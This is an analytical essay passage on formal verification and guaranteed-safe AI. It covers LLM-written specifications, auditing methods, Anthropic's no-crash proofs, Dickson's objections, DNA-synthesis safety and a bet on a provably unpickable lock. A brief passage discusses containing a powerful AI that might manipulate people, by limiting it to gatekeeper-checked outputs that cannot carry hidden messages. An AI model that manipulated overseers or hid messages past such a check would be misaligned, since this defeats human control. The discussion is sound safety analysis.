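An AI can also copy errors from the program it is supposed to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a written requirement together with faulty code. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Many of the bad specifications did no harm, because verification failed anyway. The dangerous cases were those where the verifier would accept the faulty program. Over half of these cases for every model, and 82% for GPT-5.5, arose because the model had written the program's mistake into the specification. De Millo and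 colleagues warned in 1979 that a proof loses its value when the program and its specification share mistakes. Developers can lower the risk by having the AI write the specification before it sees any code.

### Methods for auditing a specification

The central difficulty in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is that only the user knows what the user wanted, so there is no independent standard to test a specification against. But a tool can turn a formula into examples, which people are good at judging.

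Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists, a and b. GPT-4 had written it, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required the result to contain no duplicates and to satisfy, for every x,

x ∈ result → (x ∈ a and x ∈ b).

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the intended result is [2, 3]. A tool can audit the specification as follows:

1. Take an input and its correct output, and confirm that the specification accepts the pair.
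2. Replace the output with a wrong one, such as [2] or an empty list.
3. Check whether the specification rejects it.

This specification accepts both wrong outputs, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Replacing → with ↔ ("if and only if") corrects the specification. In total, the automated evaluation found three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

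The share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects is a rough score for its strength. A specification that declares every input invalid gets a perfect score, because it rejects all outputs, right or wrong. *VerusEval* (2026) prevents this by counting a rejection only if the specification accepts the input, and it tests invalid inputs separately. The score still depends on which wrong outputs are tested. If none of them contains a duplicate, the score won't show whether the specification forbids duplicates.

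Assumptions need the opposite test, in which a solver looks for any case that satisfies them rather than for a bad case that gets through. No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so this test would have exposed the mistranslated algebra. Another tool prints the assumptions for the user to judge. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), 79.8% of the programs that a verifier accepted were correct. Most of the others worked only under some extra condition, such as a certain user account already existing. The verifier listed these conditions in its output, so a user who read it could have caught the problem.

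#### Breaking the program on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues automated the trick behind their seven-line change. Their tool disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification does not require the disabled parts. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. Someone then has to decide whether each change that passes matters, because a specification may rightly ignore a log message or a shortcut that only saves time.

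They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that the combined specification allows the counter to hold any value after a single operation. Few readers would see that in the original formulas, but anyone can see that a counter that jumps from 0 to 17 after one click is wrong.

#### Translating back and comparing versions

A person who can't read formal logic can ask an AI to translate the specification back into ordinary language and compare the result with what they meant. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this round trip to find and repair mistranslations. The AI that translates back should not see the original request, or it may repeat it. Even then, an AI might recognise a famous theorem in the swapped version of the maximum rule and give the theorem's usual wording, which would hide the error. Four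 of the 40 misrepresented steps that the experts found in *LeanSide* involved a mistake in the translation back into ordinary language, and three of those four were also mistranslated into Lean.

A user can check two independent formalisations against each other without reading either in full. A solver searches for an input and output that one version accepts and the other rejects, and the user decides which version is right. This works for program specifications but can mislead with theorems. The correct maximum rule and the swapped version are both true, so a strong prover can prove that each implies the other, even though they mean different things.

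TiCoder applies the same idea to programs. It uses a language model to write several candidate programs for a request, then finds inputs on which they differ. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the user [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and ask whether the answer should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a controlled study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less taxing. This is among the best direct evidence that people can audit formal intent with the right help. But the study was small, as Lahiri says, and the tasks were short benchmark problems. An engineer might need a day, rather than seconds, to answer a question about a power grid under some rare combination of loads.

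AI reviewers can take over some of the reading. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) used one model both to write specifications for programming problems and to judge them. Tests with concrete cases rejected 191 of the model's 527 well-formed specifications. The model approved 359, including 49 that the tests had rejected. Its review therefore cut the share of known bad specifications from 36% to 14%, but it still approved about a quarter of those the tests had rejected. A different model as reviewer might share fewer of the writer's blind spots.

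### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Engineers can avoid much of this trouble by taking the specification from something they already use. Anthropic and the company Theorem did this for the 123 open-source libraries. Many such libraries come with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to the library and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size could make them fail. An automatic conversion can still contain a bug, but it won't make unannounced improvements to what the developers wrote.

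The trade-off is a narrow guarantee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists its limits. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. They concern code compiled for RISC-V processors and a model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. The guarantee also excludes functions that no fuzz test calls.

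Even with those limits, Claude's work on the proofs found and fixed hundreds of bugs that ordinary fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. Memory errors are among the most common ways attackers take over computers, so a proof that rules them out is useful even if it covers nothing else.

An image library that never crashes may still turn every picture upside down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs like this, where software breaks a rule that its developers never wrote down. Such bugs seldom cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Anthropic also proved that one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib, follows the published standard for its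 data format. That proof was possible because engineers had agreed on a detailed standard decades earlier.

Keles (2026), who is optimistic about verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The phrase can mean that a program won't crash, that it follows a standard, or, as with seL4, that it does everything its specification requires. A buyer should ask which property was verified and under what assumptions. For the fuzz tests, the answer fits in a paragraph.

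### What people can check in a specification network

A reviewer can't use any of these methods to read a formula that relies on a neural network to classify objects as stop signs or not. Some of the methods still work on such a formula, because they need only examples.

To test a detector properly, engineers must first decide what should count as a stop sign. Should the detector output "yes" for a sign on the back of a lorry, a sign in a shop window, or one held upside down by a road worker? Engineers can write the answers in a guide for the people who label the test pictures. Reviewers can read that guide and check a random sample of the labels against it. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Engineers can also adapt the TiCoder method by training several detectors separately, collecting the pictures on which they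 disagree, and asking people about those first. This method will not find pictures that all the detectors get wrong.

People can also write rules that any good detector should obey, such as giving the same answer when a picture becomes slightly brighter. A verifier can prove that a detector obeys such a rule across a range of changes. But a detector that always outputs "no" also obeys it, so the rule has the same weakness as the specification that accepted an empty list.

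Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside the network. Researchers look for internal quantities that vary with something people can name, then change those quantities and see how the output responds. Suppose they find that the detector relies on a quantity that rises when something red is at the top of a pole. They can then predict that the detector will miss a stop sign mounted on a wall and raise a false alarm for a red balloon tied to a post. If tests confirm both predictions, the reviewers will have found two faults in the detector that they might never have thought to look for.

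Such an explanation is often incomplete. If suppressing the quantity removes 90% of the detections, some other mechanism produces the remaining 10%, perhaps in the conditions where a reliable rule matters most for the driving network. An explanation in words can also misstate what the network does, just as an AI can misstate a formula when translating it back into ordinary language. For now, interpretability is better at finding faults in a specification network than at certifying that it has none.

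#### Turning the network into readable code

Another option is distillation, in which engineers train a small, readable program p to imitate the detector g, then use p in the specification in place of g. The possible errors add up, so if g is wrong on 2% of pictures and p disagrees with g on 3%, p may be wrong on up to 5%. A definition that people can read might be worth the extra error.

With camera images, though, p has to start from pixels. A program made up of a thousand tests like "pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6" is ordinary text, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it describes a stop sign.

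Distillation is much more promising when the inputs already have a meaning. Suppose a network decides whether an approach is dangerous from two numbers, the distance d in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. Engineers might find that it nearly always agrees with the rule

d < 2v + 5.

Anyone can work out that this rule gives a warning below 25 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and argue about whether that is early enough. A solver can compare the rule with the network over the full range of distances and speeds and list the regions where they differ. The engineers can then discard the network and keep the rule. They still need to know how distance and speed are measured, and if a neural network estimates them from camera images, that network remains in the trusted base.

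### Can public scrutiny keep pace?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI count openness among its main advantages, because regulators, rival companies and members of the public can criticise a written specification. Specifications involve choices about how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Ammann's thesis sets the ambitious aim of making specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and the programme is looking for ways to let groups with different interests deliberate over those choices. The thesis also notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use.

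The volume of AI-written work makes such scrutiny harder. Lahiri warns that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and that some developers now accept it with little or no review. Specifications reduce how much people must review, but often not enough. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 16 working years to read the AI-written proofs for Signal's code, but only 130 hours to read the 26,000 lines of trusted material they rely on. That is manageable for one important library, but if AI agents finished a hundred such projects a month, reviewing the trusted material alone would take about 80 people working full-time, and few people have the training.

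Reviewers would have less to read if each item covered more of the system. Lahiri notes that a single well-chosen rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of rules about its separate functions. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people review one program that generates the specifications for an entire class of tasks, so the amount of review stays the same however many tasks the AI completes. Theorem tested this on translations of code from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean, and reports that it was 350 times faster than verifying the translations by hand.

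Translation suits this method because the goal is always for the new version to mean the same as the old one. "Never crash" likewise applies to all 123 libraries. But hospitals, dams and power grids each have their own hazards, and a generator that missed one would leave it out of every specification it produced. For systems like these, people would still have to review much of the specification case by case.

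Most people affected by such a system will never read temporal logic, but many could judge a plain statement of what it promises. Residents below a dam can object to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of flooding, or ask why the figure leaves out earthquakes. It is harder for them to judge a rule that the gates must never open while a person is in the channel if a neural network decides what counts as a person. They can agree with the rule and still not know whether it protects a child crouching behind a rock. Someone would have to test the network on pictures of children behind rocks to find out.

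## Does the approach reach beyond well-understood engineering?

People have had the most success checking specifications for software. Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 critique Ammann considers one of the two most substantive, expects formal verification to remain limited to software and similar domains. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and fixed rules, while the AI threats that worry people most occur in the physical world, for which nobody has a complete set of rules.

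Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that flaws in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

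Self-driving cars are his second example. Lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Developers use formal methods, but only to check a car's behaviour against an approximate model of the road. Omohundro thinks manufacturers will eventually have to publish machine-checkable certificates to earn public trust. He accepts that the AI in the car and the society around it are harder to verify than its chips and operating system.

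Supporters of verification mostly accept Dickson's starting point, as the October 2025 post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* does. Ammann objects to Dickson's conclusion because Dickson treats anything short of certainty as a mere estimate. A proven bound on the chance of harm, relative to a cautious model, is stronger than an estimate but weaker than certainty. This reply works for Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for quantitative guarantees and not for zero risk. It works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, because they describe their approach as the only path that "guarantees safe controlled AGI" (AI with general abilities at human level or above), and Dickson had reason to take that literally.

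### Physics, missing data and the rest of the internet

Dickson argues that even with the right rules, a verifier would need to know the state of the world at the start. He gives the example of a map that Google scientists finished in 2024, which covered about a millionth of a human brain and took up 1.4 petabytes. If a threat depends on how people's bodies or minds respond, nobody will have the starting data for a precise simulation any time soon.

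Omohundro replies that people can often prove what a system will do without simulating it. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If x is the weight's distance from its resting point, m its mass and k the spring's stiffness, then

m·x″ = −k·x,

where x″ is the acceleration. The total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. If it is at most E at the start, then at every later time

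|x| ≤ √(2E/k).

If a spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the system has at most 1 joule of energy, the weight on the spring never moves more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. To guarantee this, an engineer needs an upper limit on the energy, not the weight's exact starting position and speed. Ammann makes the general point that exact starting data matter only for exact predictions.

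This answers the objection about data for springs and for much of engineering. But it relies on knowing a quantity, like energy, that limits what the system can do, and nobody knows such a quantity for a person deciding whether to believe a rumour. When a commenter doubted that such simplifications exist for large neural networks, Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and proposed constraining what they can do instead.

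He also argues that physicists already have a complete account of the laws behind everyday events, excluding extremes such as black holes, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. One commenter answered that the connection is much looser. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. Engineers get many of their models from experiments at the scale they care about. Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why. The commenters could both be right, but the first point is enough to limit a guarantee, because a model that rests on experiments is supported only under the conditions of those experiments, and a proof can't extend that evidence.

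Another commenter showed that the difficulty extends beyond physics to software, even though software is exact to the last bit. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a model of every server the program might reach.

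Omohundro would instead rebuild the server so that no request can break it. The specification would then cover one system that engineers designed, and they would no longer have to predict what every program might do to everything else. Replacing all the old servers would be a much larger task, and they would stay exposed until then. Omohundro expects the transition to be very hard and says it may cause deaths.

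### Whether AI help comes too late

Supporters hope that AI will do most of the modelling. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications. An AI at the level of a human expert would join fields where human experts have spent millions of hours and are still far from a usable model of the body. A superintelligent AI might build one, but the threats would already have arrived by then.

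Ammann answered in early 2025 that AI systems had improved within a year from solving 26% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems to solving 63%. She expects AI to help similarly with writing models. Omohundro cited researchers who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

The approach's proponents were right about proofs, but Dickson had already conceded that point. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which goes well past what most people expected in 2024. Dickson's comparison with human experts also looks weak now, because a company can run a great many expert-level agents at once. The better argument on his side is that models of the physical world have to be checked against measurements. An AI can test a proof as fast as a computer runs, but a model of a disease has to agree with experiments, and adding agents doesn't shorten a year-long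 experiment.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a device still needs some way to know that the device on the bench is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. If the product is a chatbot on a distant server, the buyer can't even look at the machine. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that can report what it is running, which would stop a supplier from secretly swapping the software. She accepts that somebody still has to trust that the hardware hasn't been tampered with, so Dickson's conclusion that proofs about physical systems need continuing inspection largely stands. Inspections also miss faults, as they did with the loose strands of wire in the West Virginia lift.

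### Three ways to read the DNA proposal

Both Dickson and *Formal Verification is Overrated* attack the idea of a DNA-synthesis machine with a safety proof. Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that people have meant different things by it. Let M be the set of sequences the machine will make and H the set of harmful ones. Everyone wants

M ∩ H = ∅,

which means that the machine makes nothing harmful. The trouble is that nobody can write down H.

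On the most ambitious reading, a verifier predicts the harm from any sequence a customer requests. Dickson has grounds for this reading, because he quotes Dalrymple and colleagues proposing proofs that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". He thinks a precise prediction would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Trusting the proof would also mean trusting a model of biology and a definition of harm. A trained network would probably have to supply much of that model, since nobody has written rules for it, and any mistakes in the network would carry over into the guarantee.

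Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant only the approved list described earlier. If A is that list, the proof has to show that M ⊆ A, which requires no biology or learned component. The biosafety board has to judge whether A contains anything harmful.

The drawback is that the machine refuses everything the board hasn't considered, including most of what a researcher working on something new would ask for. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asks what a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. A list of forbidden sequences would allow more research, but it would let through any danger that wasn't on the list. Either kind of list also works only on machines that enforce it. Omohundro notes that today's machines will make anything for anybody, so safety depends heavily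 on replacing them and on stopping people from bypassing the check.

Ammann defends a third version, which rules out a broad class of sequences without predicting what each would do. Suppose scientists know a property that every harmful sequence must have. Let N be the set of sequences with that property, so that H ⊆ N. The machine makes a sequence only if the checker can establish that it lies outside N. For example, Ammann would ask whether a virus could infect a person at all, which is far easier to answer than how ill it would make them.

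This is the kind of over-approximation that a sound world model uses, and it has the usual drawback of rejecting some safe cases. If researchers submit 1,000 harmless sequences and the checker can't clear 300 of them, the machine refuses all 300. Ammann acknowledges that her test would block some useful treatments and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

The guarantee then depends on the scientific claim that H ⊆ N. Dickson pointed out that sequences can cause different kinds of harm, and a property that is necessary for one kind may be irrelevant to another. Each kind would need its own test, and someone would have to judge that the list is complete. The checker might also use a trained network to detect the property, and people would then need a bound on how often the network fails to detect it.

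| Reading | What the proof would establish | Where the chain of trust ends | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the harm from any sequence | The predicted risk is below a limit | A model of biology and a definition of harm | Little in principle, but nobody has the model |
| Allow only an approved list | The machine makes nothing off the list | The judgement of a safety board | Anything the board hasn't approved |
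| Rule out a broad class | The machine makes nothing that might have a certain property | The assumption that all harmful sequences have it | Harmless sequences that the checker can't clear |

Dickson's objections are strong against the first reading but mostly don't apply to the second, apart from his question about whether the machine matches the proof. One commenter accused him of attacking a version nobody had proposed, which seems unfair given the sentence he quoted. The third reading is the most interesting test of guaranteed-safe AI because it would let a proof cover sequences that no person has examined. It also leads to a claim that biologists can state in a sentence and try to refute.

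### The scope that supporters concede

Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI is best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, and she does not present it as a general solution. Her examples are power grids, supply chains and research processes. She excludes safe chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and she thinks the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do.

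Large groups of people can be easier to predict than individuals, because their differences can average out. Suppose each of 100,000 households has a 10% chance of switching on a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, the number of kettles will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300, and a grid operator can plan for that without understanding any one household. But if they are all watching the same football match, half of them may switch on their kettles at half-time. So excluding individual behaviour doesn't make it safe to ignore people, because the grid model still contains an assumption about how they influence each other.

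Hatfield-Dodds finds this scope hard to reconcile with the case for urgency. He complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI, which works in open domains such as language, needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments.

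Ammann makes both, though, and connects them. The AI she wants to contain is so powerful that talking to it may be unsafe, because it could manipulate people. She proposes that nobody talk to it. It would output only a grid schedule or something equally narrow, which a gatekeeper would check. Nobody then needs a model of human psychology, provided the schedule can't carry a hidden message. This is consistent, but it makes only one use of the AI safe. If the same company also sells the model as a chatbot, the proof about the grid doesn't protect the chatbot's users.

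How much this matters depends on how much useful work such a narrow channel allows. One commenter asked for an estimate of the share of economically valuable work that would be possible. Another thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", however much verification improved. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some risky uses will always remain outside the approach. He adds that a tool which only answers questions becomes an agent if somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot.

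Ammann's other answer is that narrow guarantees can add up. A general workflow could produce many specific applications, and secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI could do. *Provably Safe AI*, a post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, begins with the prospect of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. But when a commenter with experience in cryptography pressed for details, Omohundro spoke of proving that voting systems and prediction markets work as designed. The commenter thought this was much less ambitious and would leave dangers such as AI-designed weapons untouched. Omohundro replied that it was only the first stage, since the more ambitious protections need hardware and software that nobody can break.

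The same commenter recalled that cryptographers took decades to define security properly, and that they still sometimes find mistakes in published proofs or in the definitions behind them. The comparison is useful because cryptography is about as favourable to proofs as any field could be, with exact rules and a great many experts looking for errors.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda. Others in the discussion disagreed, arguing that a developer who can't stop thieves from copying a model can't control what it does afterwards. That seems right, and it is probably the strongest link between the closed domains and the general problem. But preventing theft doesn't establish that the model is safe when the developer itself uses it.

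### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try the project, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined to bet. Someone who had worked on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

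The terms they agreed in 2024 have two deadlines:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the verification doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if somebody succeeds.
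- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were ever made, each gives half of their stake to charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance. A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong agreed to settle disputes.

At those odds, and leaving the charity outcome aside, the opponent needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. By February 2026 at the latest, the opponent had put the chance below 10%. They had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. They did not concede, because they were unsure how much AI alone might speed up progress. The first deadline is the end of December 2026, and nobody seems to have announced a verified lock.

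If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built such a lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether one is possible, but it will count against the prediction that AI would soon make projects like this cheap enough for somebody to try. An actual attempt would be more informative, because a lock is about as simple as a physical security problem gets. It has a few moving parts, which can be described without a neural network.

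It is still difficult to specify what counts as picking a lock. Commenters asked whether it includes using a custom-built device that does something no locksmith has thought of, and agreed that it shouldn't include using a robot arm to take the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Omohundro would state the guarantee relative to a class of attackers. He would also separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker probing the keyhole learns nothing about the right key.

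A reader's comment on Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) disputes whether any design could achieve this. The article is about a supposedly unpickable lock that somebody defeated and has no apparent connection with formal verification or the bet. The reader argues that a lock must react differently to the right key than to a wrong one, and that sensitive enough equipment could detect the difference from outside. A proof of the kind Omohundro wants would therefore need to state how sensitive the attacker's equipment is, and that figure would become part of the trusted base.

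### Working demonstrations

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the goal of a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. The clearest working results so far are in software. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports on what he calls vericoding, in which a neural network writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. For proving existing programs correct, the rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

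In vericoding, the learned component is the network that writes the code and the proof. It stays outside the trusted base, as in the 2026 proofs about Signal's library and the 123 open-source libraries. People still have to trust the specification, the hardware and the checker, which Tegmark says takes about 300 lines of Python. He also conjectures that smarter networks will let people extract a larger share of what the networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code. If he is right, the approach would reach further as AI improves. The success rates on programming tasks don't test his conjecture for skills such as recognising a pedestrian.

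Physical demonstrations have required more trust in learned components. The guarantees for Ma and colleagues' miniature-city car (2025) and Akinwande and colleagues' simulated braking car (2026) both depend on a trained network that generates images in place of the camera, and on the unproved assumption that these images are close enough to real ones. That puts their world models near the bottom of Dalrymple's scale.

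A power grid would be a better test of the domains Ammann favours. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one such project, which ARIA has funded at Oxford. The researchers train many small controllers to coordinate flexible devices at the edge of the grid, such as home batteries and car chargers. They have published a learning method that accounts for uncertainty and the network's limits. They also aim to make their platform work with ARIA's gatekeeper. The controllers could then stay outside the trusted base, but the gatekeeper's model would have to allow for thousands of households responding to the same prices and weather.

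The programme that Ammann directs is likely to start with microelectronics and cybersecurity. Success in either would be valuable, but these are areas where Dickson already expects verification to work.
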